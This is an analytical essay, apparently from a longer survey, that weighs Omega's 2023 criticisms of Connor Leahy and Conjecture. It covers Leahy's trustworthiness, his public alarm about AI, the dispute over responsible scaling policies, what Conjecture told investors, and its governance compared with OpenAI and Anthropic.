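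The LessWrong commenter who had known Leahy at EleutherAI wrote that outsiders' judgments of a friend "don't move the needle for me". Someone who has worked with a person for years should not change their opinion much because of a few incidents they probably already knew about. A stranger can learn from the comment that at least one close colleague still trusted Leahy. But the commenter did not rebut any of the incidents, and a friend might have stayed loyal even if Omega had been right.

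Marius defended much of Conjecture's work but had reservations about Leahy. He could imagine working productively with him but thought Leahy's personality might not suit everyone. He also listed the company's leadership style among his main criticisms, without saying what was wrong with it. These complaints concern what Leahy was like to work for, which is separate from whether people could trust him.

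The commenter, apparently janus, thought that Omega's "exhaustive, one-sided nitpicking" of Leahy's character had weakened its criticism of the research by giving the impression that Omega would say anything bad it could find. A reader on the EA Forum similarly felt that much of the post mocked Conjecture for being young and ambitious and for sometimes failing, but accepted that this was not its main argument. Including the GPT-2 episode probably weakened Omega's case overall. It was the oldest incident and the one Leahy had dealt with most openly, so it made the more serious concerns about EleutherAI easier to dismiss.

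*Against Anonymous Hit Pieces* said that anonymous critics could easily abuse accusations of bad character, though it accepted that anonymity can be useful for whistleblowing and other very sensitive matters. The objection is weak against the three public charges, because readers can check the GPT-2 figures or Stability AI's acknowledgements without knowing who collected them. It is stronger against Omega's general verdict that Leahy lacked rigour and took risks. That verdict depended on which incidents Omega included and how much weight it gave each one, and readers could not tell whether the people deciding had a grudge.

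Helm-Burger thought Omega was criticising Leahy for being a charismatic leader rather than a senior academic with a list of published papers, and he called this criticism nonsense. In his view, a chief executive needs to know enough to hire good technical people, then coordinate and inspire them and promote the company. A soil scientist agreed, saying that their own boss was not an academic and that most scientists mainly want someone who can keep the salaries coming and the stakeholders calm.

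Omega replied that it had criticised the lack of a senior technical expert on the team, not Leahy in particular, and that it had not commented on his leadership skills. Readers gave the reply an agreement score of minus 5. When someone asked which part readers disagreed with, another user suggested that Omega had answered a question about management, while Helm-Burger had meant leadership in the wider sense of running a start-up.

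Omega was right that Helm-Burger had missed its main concerns, which were about honesty and judgment. A chief executive need not be a leading scientist, but he must describe the company's work accurately and recognise when a project is dangerous. Omega was wrong to say that it had never commented on Leahy's leadership. It wrote in its critique that Leahy and his co-founders had limited experience of expanding research organisations and that he was unwilling to take feedback from outsiders. It also praised him for building a medium-sized organisation in his early twenties.

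Omega used the phrase "character and trustworthiness" for all four of its grounds, but the three public ones mostly concern carelessness, overoptimism and sudden changes of direction. These are real faults in someone who runs a company with dangerous secrets. They do not show that Leahy would lie to a funder or an official, and Omega's evidence for that came almost entirely from people it could not name. Without the confidential allegations, a reader could reasonably want Leahy to have more supervision but would have little reason to call him dishonest.

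### What might have changed Omega's mind

Omega did not say what would convince it that Leahy was trustworthy. Besides the stronger governance and high-quality research that it wanted before it would recommend funding, it mentioned a few other things that might improve its opinion of him or the company:

- more openness from Leahy about his beliefs and plans;
- a clear account of how Conjecture's work would reduce the danger from AI, with safeguards against the pressures that Omega thought had diverted EleutherAI;
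- more information about how the company chose and carried out its research.

Of the requests, only the one for openness depends mainly on Leahy's own conduct. It is also the hardest to verify, because outsiders cannot easily tell whether someone has become more candid or just more careful. Conjecture could have met the governance request by changing its legal structure, which anyone could then have checked.

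## Leahy's public statements and dealings with governments

Leahy was already one of the most outspoken people in AI safety, though Omega wanted him to be more open about his beliefs. *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* links to eight press interviews with him and about as many podcast episodes. As Omega understood it, he also did a lot of outreach to British policymakers and to capabilities researchers at other AI companies. Omega objected that Leahy's warnings were alarmist and that Conjecture had overstated its standing to officials.

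### "God-like" AI and the 99 per cent

Leahy called AGI "god-like" in several interviews, including with CNN and Sifted, a news site about European start-ups. Omega doubted that this framing was helpful. The word fits superintelligence better than AGI in the usual sense, since a machine about as capable as a person would not be god-like. Using it for AGI makes sense mainly for someone who expects AGI to lead quickly to superintelligence.

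Leahy also wanted AI developers to stop. In October 2023, he and Gabriel Alfour wrote in *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* that in a saner world all progress towards AGI would already have stopped, and that unless it stopped there was "more than a 10% chance we all die". The figure was probably not Leahy's own best estimate, because the two men were describing a belief they thought many people in AI safety held privately, and so had reason to pick a number that most of those people would accept.

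Leahy's critics gave more attention to another figure, his reported 99 per cent confidence in AGI by 2100. The figure is second-hand. Neither Omega nor the commenter who raised it, probably Ryan Carey, quoted Leahy or explained what he meant by AGI.

The commenter accepted that a probability above 90 per cent can be normal, but 99 per cent is a much stronger claim than 90, because it cuts the chance of no AGI this century from one in ten to one in a hundred. That remaining 1 per cent has to cover war, economic collapse, an unexpected technical barrier and a lasting ban. If Leahy meant the figure literally, he gave such a ban almost no chance, although he wanted developers to stop. He may have hoped only for a delay long enough to solve alignment, or he may have meant that the probability was 99 per cent if nobody intervened.

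Some people complained about Leahy's manner. Vasco, an EA Forum user, counted 42 uses of the word "stupid" in a 65-minute episode of the Future of Life Institute's podcast, but did not know whether this revealed anything about Leahy's character. The commenter who objected to the 99 per cent had also heard several times about Leahy ranting at an effective altruism party about the harm done by interpretability research. Neither story shows that his warnings were wrong, but an official who found him rude might have paid less attention to them.

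### The staff survey and the worry about groupthink

The same commenter was uneasy that most of Conjecture's staff, including non-researchers, expected AGI within seven years, thought it more than 60 per cent likely to end in ruin, and had tweeted about it. The commenter said this "at-least makes one wonder about groupthink".

These figures appear to come from a survey that Conjecture (2023) published on its website on 22 May, three weeks before Omega's critique. Maris Sala ran the survey in April and received 23 responses from people across the company's teams. Omega counted at least 22 employees, so Sala may have heard from nearly everyone. Sala based the questions on earlier public surveys and prediction markets so that readers could compare the answers with outsiders'.

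"Ruin" is the commenter's word. According to *Conjecture internal survey*, one question was how likely it was that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Someone who answered 60 per cent therefore did not necessarily think there was a 60 per cent chance that everyone would die.

The staff were still very pessimistic by most standards. In a large survey of AI researchers that year, only 38 to 51 per cent, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. Among 59 leading figures in AI safety and existential risk who answered a survey in February 2026, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25 per cent.

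One EA Forum user thought the non-research staff's shared views on AGI simply reflected who applies to work at Conjecture, and would not worry if Greenpeace's non-research staff had extreme views about the environment. Another replied that this would worry them somewhat, because if a group selects its members for anything other than getting at the truth, its consensus is useless to everyone else. A third asked why staff who did no research should not have an opinion about AGI and tweet it. The reply was that the problem was them all having the same opinion, which sounded like a cult.

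The first commenter then made the point more carefully, saying that at older organisations such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, some researchers had always held more mainstream views, and the non-research staff had usually been closer to the mainstream than the researchers. Conjecture did not seem to have this range of views. The commenter thought this gave people who already expected AGI to take longer a reason for suspicion, but did not think it proved the staff wrong.

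The Greenpeace comparison is a fairly good reply to the charge of groupthink, because it explains how people could agree without pressure to conform. It also makes their agreement worthless as evidence about AI, since 23 pessimistic answers reflect a company's recruitment if it attracts only people who already expect disaster. The talk of a single shared opinion was an exaggeration, though, because "most" of 23 people can be as few as 12.

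One of Conjecture's founders, probably Alfour, later described how groupthink can arise among honest people. In *On lies and liars*, a follow-up to the October post, he argued that a group gradually collects ready answers to newcomers' objections, and that honest recruits find these answers reasonable and then repeat them as if they had worked them out themselves. He was mostly describing ideological groups and political insiders, but he accepted that the same is true of any group.

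Conjecture published its staff's opinions, which allowed outsiders to criticise them. A reader quoted in the comments on *Conjecture internal survey* found the results helpful and encouraged other organisations to publish their staff's opinions too.

### Alarm and unilateral action

Omega did not explain in detail how Leahy's alarmism would damage the field's credibility. In October, Eli Tyre gave the best account of how this could happen, in a long comment under *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*. Tyre had talked to people working on AI policy while helping to evaluate a grant, and many of them worried about newcomers "poisoning the well".

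In Tyre's example, some enthusiastic young people come to Washington to meet congressional staff. They propose a licensing scheme for AI but make basic mistakes about what is politically possible. The staff are polite, then laugh about the meeting over drinks. Six months later, an established think tank proposes nearly the same scheme and finds that the staff already associate it with fools. Tyre believed this could really happen, because officials have little time to read reports and judge an idea partly by who supports it. But Tyre was describing Washington from a distance, and Leahy's contacts were mainly in London.

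Omega called Conjecture's outreach unilateral because damage of this kind falls on people who had no say in the decision. An EA Forum commenter connected the charge with the unilateralist's curse, the tendency of a group to do harmful things when any member can act alone. If ten organisations are each considering the same harmful approach to a government, and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it good, the chance that all ten hold back is 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent. At least one will therefore go ahead about 65 per cent of the time.

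Requiring people to seek agreement first is the obvious remedy, but it has a drawback when the approach would do good. The table is based on the assumption that each organisation also has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging a helpful approach harmful.

| Rule | Chance that a harmful approach goes ahead | Chance that nobody makes a helpful approach |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the ten may act | 65% | about 1 in 10 billion |
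| At least six must agree | 0.015% | 0.16% |
| All ten must agree | about 1 in 10 billion | 65% |

A majority vote gives by far the best balance, but AI safety organisations had no way to vote on who should talk to ministers. In practice, the argument means that someone whose peers mostly oppose a plan should take this as evidence that the plan is bad.

That evidence is weaker if the peers have all made the same mistake. If the ten organisations always agree with one another, a harmful approach goes ahead 10 per cent of the time under any of the three rules, so voting does not reduce the risk. Conjecture's complaint about the Bay Area consensus was in effect a claim that its peers shared a mistake. An outsider cannot easily tell whether a dissenter has avoided a shared error or is the one in ten who is wrong.

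Leahy was also not simply acting alone, since he and Alfour named two other people who had clearly and publicly called for a stop, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Omega never showed that most people in the field had asked Leahy not to talk to officials, or that he knew they objected.

The LessWrong commenter who had condensed the critique into twelve claims asked why Omega considered Leahy a unilateralist. Omega answered that building relationships is unilateralist "when it can decrease goodwill amongst policymakers". By that definition, almost anyone who meets an official is acting unilaterally, because any meeting can go badly. The definition also leaves out what makes unilateralism a criticism, which is going ahead despite the judgment of others.

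### In defence of raising the alarm

One EA Forum commenter asked whether alarm might be the right response to an alarming situation. Another replied that, because of the unilateralist's curse, it is not enough for the situation to look alarming to the person raising the alarm. The first commenter found it ironic for effective altruists to bring up the curse, and considered them responsible for its worst cases because they had supported DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic and so helped start the AI race.

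The same commenter doubted that alarmism could do harm on balance, because if nobody acted, everyone would be dead in a few years anyway. This follows only if disaster is nearly certain. Another commenter thought it was not, and gave the large AI companies a better than even chance of solving alignment in time. This user's main reason was that current AI systems show little sign of instrumental convergence, the supposed tendency of an AI system with almost any goal to seek power as a means to it. If things may well turn out all right without Leahy, his outreach could make them worse, so how much alarm is too much depends on how great the danger is.

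The defence based on Leahy's press coverage is more concrete. The commenter with the twelve claims was usually glad when Leahy talked to a reporter and thought he had improved most of the articles that mentioned him. Leahy gave reporters the strongest case for taking the risk seriously, and they often presented it favourably. The commenter admitted to knowing little about public relations, but asked Omega to point to specific things Leahy had done wrong. Omega's only specific example was the word "god-like", which is weak support for a charge of alarmism when at least eight of Leahy's press interviews were available to examine.

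Another EA Forum user suggested that extreme demands can help moderate ones. The user's example was the chemist Linus Pauling, who campaigned against nuclear weapons in the 1950s and 1960s. Pauling sued the Eisenhower administration for endangering him and everyone else with fallout from nuclear tests, later sued the Kennedy administration, and picketed the White House. According to the user, this made mainstream disarmament proposals look reasonable by comparison.

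Pauling's example and Tyre's lead to opposite predictions about the same behaviour. Which prediction holds probably depends on how officials classify the speaker. If they see him as one end of a range of opinion, people nearer the middle gain from the contrast, but if they see him as representing the whole field, everyone in it shares his reputation. So it would matter a good deal if Conjecture had told officials that it spoke for AI safety.

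### What Conjecture told officials about itself

Omega's confidential sources said that Conjecture presented its people to the government as "experts with stature" in AI safety when they were not. Omega did not quote anything Conjecture said to an official.

The LessWrong user TurnTrout asked in a comment on *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* what Omega meant by these words. Omega replied that it did not consider Conjecture as expert as organisations like Redwood and ARC, the alignment teams at the large AI companies, or academic groups like the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley. Its main reason was the quality of Conjecture's research. On stature, Omega said that many senior researchers did not regard Conjecture as a top alignment organisation. A handful of them had reviewed the draft critique and not disputed this point.

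Erik, a researcher at CHAI, thought research quality was the wrong test and that a government needs someone who has thought hard about the problem, has intelligent things to say about it, knows the range of opinion in the field and understands AI in general. Judging mostly by Leahy's talks and podcast appearances, Erik thought Leahy did decently on all of these. Erik could name people who were more expert, but put their number "closer to 10 than 100". The field was small and had produced little so far, so an expert in it did not need to know as much as an expert in string theory.

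Erik also found it strange to rank expertise by employer. He said some people at CHAI worked entirely on the danger of human extinction, while others hardly thought about safety and knew no more about it than most of Conjecture's staff. Erik was in the first group, but he did not think anyone should trust his opinion over that of someone at Conjecture just because he worked at CHAI. Omega replied that it had made a typo and meant to compare Conjecture with the alignment leaders and researchers at these organisations. This addressed Erik's point about employers but not his definition of an expert.

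Erik's definition is the better one for this purpose, since a minister who wants to know whether to worry about AI does not need someone who wrote the best interpretability paper. On that definition, Leahy could honestly have called himself an expert. A claim to stature, however, is about what other people in the field think. Omega's evidence on this was somewhat better, though it was largely that reviewers had not objected. Erik suggested it would have been more clearly wrong to present views that are very controversial within AI safety as if everyone in the field agreed on them. He had no idea whether Conjecture had done this, and Omega had not accused it of that.

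The allegation that Conjecture was losing goodwill among policymakers is even harder to assess. The commenter with the twelve claims asked who was reporting it, since a parliamentary aide would know much more than a stranger in a chat room. The commenter also cited a recent government announcement as strong evidence that officials were listening to concerns about alignment. The announcement does not contradict Omega's sources, because officials can take AI risk seriously and still be tired of Conjecture.

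### The quarrel over responsible scaling policies

Four months after Omega accused Leahy of misrepresentation, he and Alfour accused much of the AI safety community of lying. They were angry about responsible scaling policies, under which a developer tests its models for dangerous abilities and promises to pause if its safeguards are not good enough. Anthropic had adopted one, and ARC was promoting the idea as a "pragmatic middle ground" between a moratorium and doing nothing.

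Leahy and Gabe said that many people had told them privately that all progress towards AGI should ideally stop. These people thought a stop was politically impossible and feared losing influence if they called for one, so they publicly supported something milder. Leahy and Gabe considered this lying, whatever the motive, because it predictably left everyone else with false beliefs. It also hurt their own campaign, because when they asked politicians and others for a stop, people told them that most of the AI safety community disagreed. They complained that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had used his company's policy to make a moratorium look like the most extreme position.

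This is close to the effect the EA Forum user described with Pauling. A radical demand had made a moderate policy look sensible, and the radicals did not like it. This suggests that Leahy's campaign may have helped the companies he opposed get the milder rules they preferred.

The post accused Paul Christiano, ARC's founder, of "the loudest silence". In the first reply, someone who was apparently Christiano denied ever hiding his views. He often said that the risk would be lower if developers could agree to build AI later and more slowly. He usually added that this would be costly and politically difficult, and he expected it to require clearer evidence of danger.

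A commenter whom others called Ryan argued that many of the people accused of hiding a belief did not hold it. He thought that scaling policies, if a regulator enforced them well, could bring the risk below 5 per cent, partly by stopping development when necessary. People who agreed with him could honestly prefer these policies to an immediate stop. Ryan also thought that Leahy and Alfour had confused a pause in training larger models with a halt to all progress, including progress in chips and software. He thought the wider halt would be more useful but extremely hard to arrange. Another commenter asked why he was confident that the policies would ever trigger a pause, since a company could always say that stopping alone would achieve nothing.

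Other replies partly supported the accusation. One commenter would "absolutely press" a magic button that stopped progress towards AGI for 50 years, but did not think it very important for everyone to announce such views. A second commenter described a Senate hearing where a senator asked Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND Corporation, what risk AGI posed and how soon it might matter. Matheny said he did not know, then listed some useful regulations. This commenter believed Matheny was much more worried than he had let on, while another reader thought he had simply been unsure about the timing.

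Tyre agreed with almost everything in the post except its framing. Tyre wrote that policy advisers often talk about AI-designed bioweapons because officials find them easier to believe in, and leave out their greater fear that AI will take over. Tyre would call this lying only if advisers played down the danger when asked directly, but argued that views that sound extreme will continue to sound that way if all advisers avoid stating them.

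Many objections concerned the word "lying". One reader argued that they take iron supplements once a week and never mention it, so most people who meet them have a false belief about it, but nobody would call them a liar. A harsher objection was that the phrase "lying for personal gain" was misleading by the post's own standard, because it suggests selfishness to most people, while the post was about people who wanted influence in order to prevent a catastrophe. *On lies and liars* replied that lying includes anything that predictably makes people more wrong, including omissions and even accidents.

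This definition is so broad that it would also cover Leahy if Omega's sources were right. The follow-up warns readers that anyone they listen to who "says different things to different people" is lying to them. Omega had accused Leahy of doing almost exactly this with investors and effective altruists.

Someone who worked with Christiano at ARC thought the post had broken an important rule of debate by accusing people of bad faith without very strong evidence. Once a person treats an opponent's words as tactics, the two can no longer work out together what is true. Omega had similarly complained in June that some of Conjecture's staff often implied that their critics had hidden motives. That complaint relied on private conversations, but the October post was public and had Leahy's name on it.

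The post also counts against another of Omega's worries, that Leahy tells people whatever they will find most compelling. In it, he told a community that included possible donors and recruits that many of its members were liars. He was not trying to please this audience, though he may have behaved differently with investors or officials.

The argument soon moved beyond the forums when a campaign group called Control AI hired a truck to drive around Parliament Square in London with a video of Christiano giving a 10 to 20 per cent chance of an AI takeover. The back of the truck carried the words "Responsible Scaling: No checks, No limits, No control". Eric Neyman of ARC thought the truck was probably in part an attack on Christiano and asked Leahy and Alfour to disclose any connection with the group, which had been anonymous. The group's website named nobody on 18 October but later identified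 Andrea Miotti, who also worked at Conjecture, as its director.

Some readers thought the truck was fair advocacy because it accurately quoted Christiano, a serious source. Others defended anonymous political speech in general. But Conjecture had wanted its critics to speak on the record, so an anonymous campaign by a member of its staff was hard to defend. The episode did not show that Leahy had organised the campaign.

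### After 2023

Calls for candour continued after the dispute. *Safety researchers should take a public stance* (2025) urged researchers to say openly that "a saner world would coordinate not to build existentially dangerous intelligences", at least until people know how to build them safely. Leahy and Alfour had used nearly the same words two years earlier. The later post allowed researchers to protect their political influence by not calling the current situation insane, a concession Leahy and Alfour would probably have rejected.

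By 2026 Leahy was still campaigning publicly, and leaders of the large AI companies were themselves calling for slower development. These facts don't show what difference his outreach made, so they don't establish that he was right to raise the alarm or that doing so did the field no harm. Company leaders could see what their own models were able to do, and might have changed their minds even if he had never given an interview. Officials might also have come to take the risk seriously despite his outreach.

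Readers of the October post had already disagreed about who deserved credit for public concern. One thought the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic had made Leahy's work far easier, since he regularly quoted their admissions that AI could be catastrophic. This reader expected that if Meta and Nvidia had been in the lead, their executives would have dismissed the idea as science fiction. Another replied that AI scientists would have begun to worry once the systems became impressive, whoever had built them. Testimony from the officials who met Leahy would be more useful than either guess.

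## Products, investors and control of the company

Conjecture had to explain itself to officials and to investors, who expected it to make money. Omega doubted that the company's leaders knew how to make money without adding to the AI race they wanted to stop. It also alleged that they described Conjecture to investors as a product company and to effective altruists as a safety company.

### Verbalize and the products meant to follow it

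Verbalize was Conjecture's online service for consumers that turned recorded speech into text. In *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, Omega called it easy to use but no more powerful than free models such as Whisper, which OpenAI had published in 2022. This was only an impression, since Omega knew of no detailed test. It also overlooked that Verbalize could reportedly tell speakers apart, which is useful for transcribing interviews and which Whisper does not do on its own.

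The feature was useful but gave Conjecture little protection from competitors. Programmers could already combine Whisper with free software that separates speakers, and Omega pointed out that Fireflies, Otter and Gong were selling similar services.

Omega estimated that about a third of Conjecture's team, or roughly seven of 22 people, worked on products, but did not explain how it reached this figure. Marius said that about eight people had worked on the public research. If both figures are right, Conjecture had about as many people building products as publishing research, and the rest were managers, support staff or people working on policy or secret projects.

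Verbalize was supposed to be one product among many. Leahy had said that Conjecture would build "a reliable pipeline to build and test new product ideas" on top of its own internal language models. A small team could then have tried many ideas cheaply and dropped the failures, much as the researchers did with their short projects. Omega thought this was less harmful than OpenAI's approach of directly building the most advanced models, but worried that a popular product might draw money into the whole industry by showing investors that language models were profitable, and might also force Conjecture into the race.

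### How a good product might lead to the race

Omega argued that Conjecture would have to show a route to profit before it could raise more money, because many of its investors, as far as Omega knew, had little interest in alignment. Omega feared that if Conjecture built a promising product, a competitor would copy it using a stronger model, and Conjecture would then have to choose between training an equally strong model and renting one.

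The first part of this argument is sound. Venture capitalists normally expect a return, and Verbalize had competitors from the start. An EA Forum commenter made a similar general point, that a for-profit company without special safeguards will quite often behave like any other.

The claim that Conjecture would be forced to choose between training and renting models is more speculative. Customers also care about price, privacy and how well a product works with their other software, so they may not always move to the product with the strongest model. Conjecture could have kept a small group of customers, used free models, or given up on a product when a better one appeared. Verbalize did not need a leading language model, because transcription is a much narrower task.

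Training a leading model would also have been far beyond Conjecture's means. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in April 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train, about ten times what Conjecture raised in 2022. Conjecture could not have begun to spend that much unnoticed, because it would first have needed a much larger investment, and the new investors would probably have wanted more influence. This makes Omega's outcome less likely but supports its view that Conjecture should settle who controlled the company before the next large investment.

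Conjecture could have afforded to rent a model from OpenAI, and as a company of about twenty people it would have been such a small customer that its payments would hardly have changed how fast OpenAI could move. The objection to renting is stronger as a matter of principle, since Conjecture would have been funding work it wanted OpenAI to stop.

Omega had allowed for a product that was hard to copy, but did not consider whether cognitive emulation could be one. A bank or hospital might pay for an AI system whose reasoning its staff could inspect, even if it was less capable than GPT-4. If a competitor copied the method, Conjecture's investors would lose money, but safer systems would spread, which was the company's stated purpose. This plan depended on the method working, which Omega had good reason to doubt.

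Conjecture had tried to raise a large investment round from people sympathetic to effective altruism so that it could remain mainly a research organisation. The round largely failed, and the company turned to venture capital. Omega thought that Conjecture might similarly "hit a wall" with its products and start training larger models to get better results. This prediction rested mostly on Omega's view of Leahy's past, and Omega said that the risk was much smaller than the one from Anthropic.

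Together, the two predictions imply that Conjecture would join the race whether its products succeeded or failed. Because they start from opposite assumptions, each needs its own evidence, and Omega had little for either. Omega also made a more modest, practical request, asking Conjecture to write down how it would serve both investors and the AI safety community and to let both groups review the plan. Conjecture could have done that without revealing any research.

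### What the investors heard

Omega's critique briefly reports complaints, which Omega considered credible, about how Conjecture dealt with investors. One experienced technical AI safety researcher recalled Leahy saying that he would tell investors the company was very interested in making products, although its main focus was AI safety.

When Marius challenged Omega in the comments, Omega said several sources had told it that Conjecture was offering venture capitalists a much more product-focused vision than it offered effective altruists. These sources had spoken either to the investors or to Conjecture leaders who had taken part in the negotiations. Omega was "fairly confident" that the company described itself differently to the two groups, but said readers could reasonably discount the claim because Omega could not reveal more.

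A source who spoke to an investor may know what the investor understood, while one who spoke to a negotiator may know what Conjecture meant to say. Agreement between them would be fairly good evidence, but Omega did not say how many sources of each kind it had or whether they were describing the same meetings. Omega was also passing on its sources' reports of what other people had told them.

Another weakness of the researcher's recollection is that Leahy was telling someone who worked on AI safety what he would say to investors. If he adjusted his story to his listener, as Omega feared, he might have exaggerated the company's devotion to safety when speaking to the researcher. The recollection suggests that he was willing to tell investors and the researcher different stories, but it does not establish which was closer to the truth.

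Current and former Conjecture employees gave Marius a different account when he asked them. They said Leahy had been very direct with investors about wanting to reduce the risk of catastrophe from AI. As far as Marius knew, every investor had understood the company's purpose, and products were openly part of its plan. He said investors often care about ideology as well as profit, especially individuals who invest their own money. The Conjecture investors he knew of, some of whom he could not name, seemed fairly sympathetic to safety by the standards of venture capital.

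Marius had not spoken to any investors. When Omega asked how close his sources had been to the negotiations, he said he could not share that. His account therefore has much the same weakness as Omega's, and his sources also had a reason to defend their employer or former colleagues. He recognised that the two sets of sources contradicted each other and said he could not confidently decide between them, but he objected that Omega had sounded too sure.

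Rohin thought it "extremely reasonable" to assume, without other evidence, that venture capitalists want profit. He said that because some Conjecture staff disagreed with Omega, somebody was probably wrong, but he saw no strong reason to think it was Omega. After Marius explained his position further, Rohin found it reasonable too.

Rohin's assumption supports Omega's argument about commercial pressure much more than its allegation about honesty. A founder can describe a company accurately to an investor who cares only about profit, and the investor may still decide to take the risk. Such an investor gives the founder a motive to play down research that will never make money, but that motive is weak evidence that he did so.

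Omega gave Nat Friedman as an example of an unsympathetic investor, saying he had expressed scepticism about AI safety on Twitter. But Friedman also sponsored EleutherAI. If he did so before investing in Conjecture, he probably knew what Leahy thought about AI, and he may have backed the founders because he expected them to build something valuable whatever their motives.

### Emphasis or deception

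Under questioning, Omega narrowed the allegation to a claim that the pitch gave the impression that Conjecture was primarily focused on products. Omega was not claiming that Conjecture had hidden its interest in alignment from investors, which would have been almost impossible for a company that had announced its purpose in public. It also accepted that the company might have been more open with some investors than with others.

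Most founders change the emphasis of a pitch for different audiences. A company that does research and sells software can honestly spend most of a meeting with investors on the software and most of a meeting with a charity on the research. A founder deceives an audience by intentionally or knowingly leaving it with a false belief that matters to its decision. For example, a company that already plans to spend most of its money on research misleads an investor if it says most of the money will go into products, but not if it talks at length about products and also shows the investor an accurate budget.

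A difference in emphasis explains the evidence Omega published about as well as deception does. The researcher's recollection suggests deception, because in it Leahy contrasts what he will tell investors with what the company mainly does. But it is one person's memory of a remark, and slightly different wording, such as "We tell investors about the products, though most of us work on safety," could describe an honest pitch.

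Omega did not date the pitches its sources described, and the timing also matters. Conjecture discussed its plans with effective altruist funders in August 2022, and by November its leaders had decided that they should have built products and gone to venture capitalists sooner. A safety-focused pitch in August and a product-focused pitch the following spring might both have been accurate.

A few documents would probably settle the question:

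- the presentations Conjecture gave to investors and to effective altruist funders in the same period;
- the budgets that went with them, especially any division of money and staff between products and research;
- the investment agreements, which might say what the company could spend the money on;
- later reports to investors, which would show whether the company's actual spending surprised them.

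Conjecture had offered to publish its August 2022 discussions with the funders if the other participants agreed. Those discussions would not have shown what it told investors, which was in private presentations and contracts. Investors could also have disclosed what they were told, but none seems to have complained publicly, and those with the strongest complaints may have preferred to keep quiet about a bad investment.

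Even if Leahy had been entirely candid with everyone, Conjecture would still have made promises to two groups that might later want different things. If they did, the outcome would depend on who controlled the company.

### Who held the votes

According to Omega, the three founders together had most of the votes, and venture capitalists owned about a third of the company. This is consistent with the founders' 2022 claim that they had kept complete control, if control means being able to outvote everyone else.

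However, a majority shared by three people does not give any one of them control, and some decisions need more than a simple majority. Under English law, shareholders can remove a director with more than half of the votes, but need at least three-quarters to change a company's articles, which are its internal rules. Suppose Conjecture was an English company with one vote per share, and each founder held 20 per cent of the shares, investors 33 per cent and staff 7 per cent. The table shows who could then have made three decisions if everyone voted.

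| Decision | Votes needed | Who could have made it in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Remove Leahy as a director | More than 50% | The investors and one other founder (53%) |
| Change the articles | At least 75% | The three founders with some of the investors |
| Repeal the infohazard policy | None | The chief executive |

The real shareholdings may have been different, and private agreements often give founders extra protection or investors extra vetoes. Still, the example suggests that Leahy's control of the company may have depended on the other founders more than Omega's account implies. It also shows that the founders might have needed the investors' help to adopt Omega's main proposal.

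That proposal was springing governance, in which voting control passes to an independent board after a set trigger. Omega suggested signs of AGI, a limit on total investment, or a limit on the company's valuation as possible triggers.

A financial trigger is easy to check, but money is only a rough guide to danger. A company might pass the limit while selling harmless software, or stay below it after making a dangerous discovery. Signs of AGI would track the danger much more closely, but people disagree about what they are, and the founders would have a strong incentive to say that they had not seen any. Secrecy makes this worse because, unless the board had its own access to Conjecture's projects, it would have to rely on Leahy to report the discovery that would take away his control.

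Omega also left the choice of board members to Conjecture, which could have picked friends. Even a board of friends would have been an improvement in one respect, because its members would have held no shares whose value depended on the decision. Investors might have objected because a board without shares could refuse to release a profitable product.

### The force of the infohazard policy

According to *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, Conjecture had repeatedly cited its infohazard policy as a reason to trust it over other AI companies. Omega thought this gave the policy too much credit. The policy was an internal rule, and to the best of Omega's knowledge, either Leahy, as chief executive, or a majority of the owners could overturn it. An employee who deliberately leaked a secret would lose their job, but nobody could punish the company's leaders for changing the rules.

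The policy also made a bad change harder to notice, because few employees knew about projects other than their own. If Leahy had relaxed the rules to sell something, most of his staff might not have known what he was about to release. They could have objected to the decision in general without being able to say whether it was dangerous.

A change towards openness is the more serious risk, because tightening a rule later does not take back what the company has already published. Conjecture could have reduced this risk by giving a second person full access and requiring that person's consent before making any secret project public. Leahy could not have cancelled this requirement alone if it had been in the company's articles or in a contract with an outside organisation.

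Omega noted that staff can also hold a company to account by leaving, and gave the example of the safety researchers who left OpenAI and founded Anthropic. But Omega also blamed Anthropic for worsening the AI race, so people who leave in protest may slow their old employer and still build a new competitor.

The commenter who had reduced Omega's critique to twelve claims agreed that the policy's lack of legal force was bad, but thought it was better than no policy and that merely having one put Conjecture "leagues above" OpenAI and Anthropic. Omega answered that a revocable policy was weaker than either company's corporate structure. They were comparing different protections. Conjecture's infohazard policy gave it more control than the other two companies had over who learned about dangerous research, but almost nothing in its corporate structure allowed anyone to overrule its chief executive.

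### OpenAI and Anthropic as the standard

Omega wanted effective altruist donors to insist that Conjecture's governance be at least as good as OpenAI's and Anthropic's. In June 2023 a non-profit controlled OpenAI's commercial arm, which capped investors' returns. Anthropic was a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. Omega had read reports that a committee of outsiders could also change Anthropic's board, but said it knew too little to judge whether that was better than OpenAI's arrangement.

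The commenter with the twelve claims called this comparison "just absurd". The commenter said that OpenAI's charter was a laughing stock and had not stopped its leaders from creating a for-profit company once they saw they could make money. The commenter had also once searched for the names of Anthropic's directors and found nothing. If OpenAI turned out to have excellent governance, the commenter would conclude that governance mattered little, because OpenAI had behaved so badly.

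Five months later, on 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI's non-profit dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all of the company's employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the company's largest investor, offered to hire them. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. The directors had the legal power to remove him but could not keep the company running without its staff and its main source of money and computing power.

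OpenAI later planned to end the non-profit's control, but dropped the plan in May 2025 after discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states. In October 2025 the commercial arm became a public benefit corporation and stopped capping investors' profits. The non-profit kept the right to appoint the directors but held only about a quarter of the shares.

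Anthropic published its own governance arrangement in September 2023, three months after Omega's critique. It gave a trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, the power to elect a share of the board that would grow to a majority as time passed and the company raised more money. This gradual increase is close to what Omega had proposed for Conjecture. However, a large enough majority of Anthropic's shareholders can change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. The trust has since appointed directors, including the former Netflix chief executive Reed Hastings in 2025, but its power does not seem to have been tested in a public conflict with Anthropic's management.

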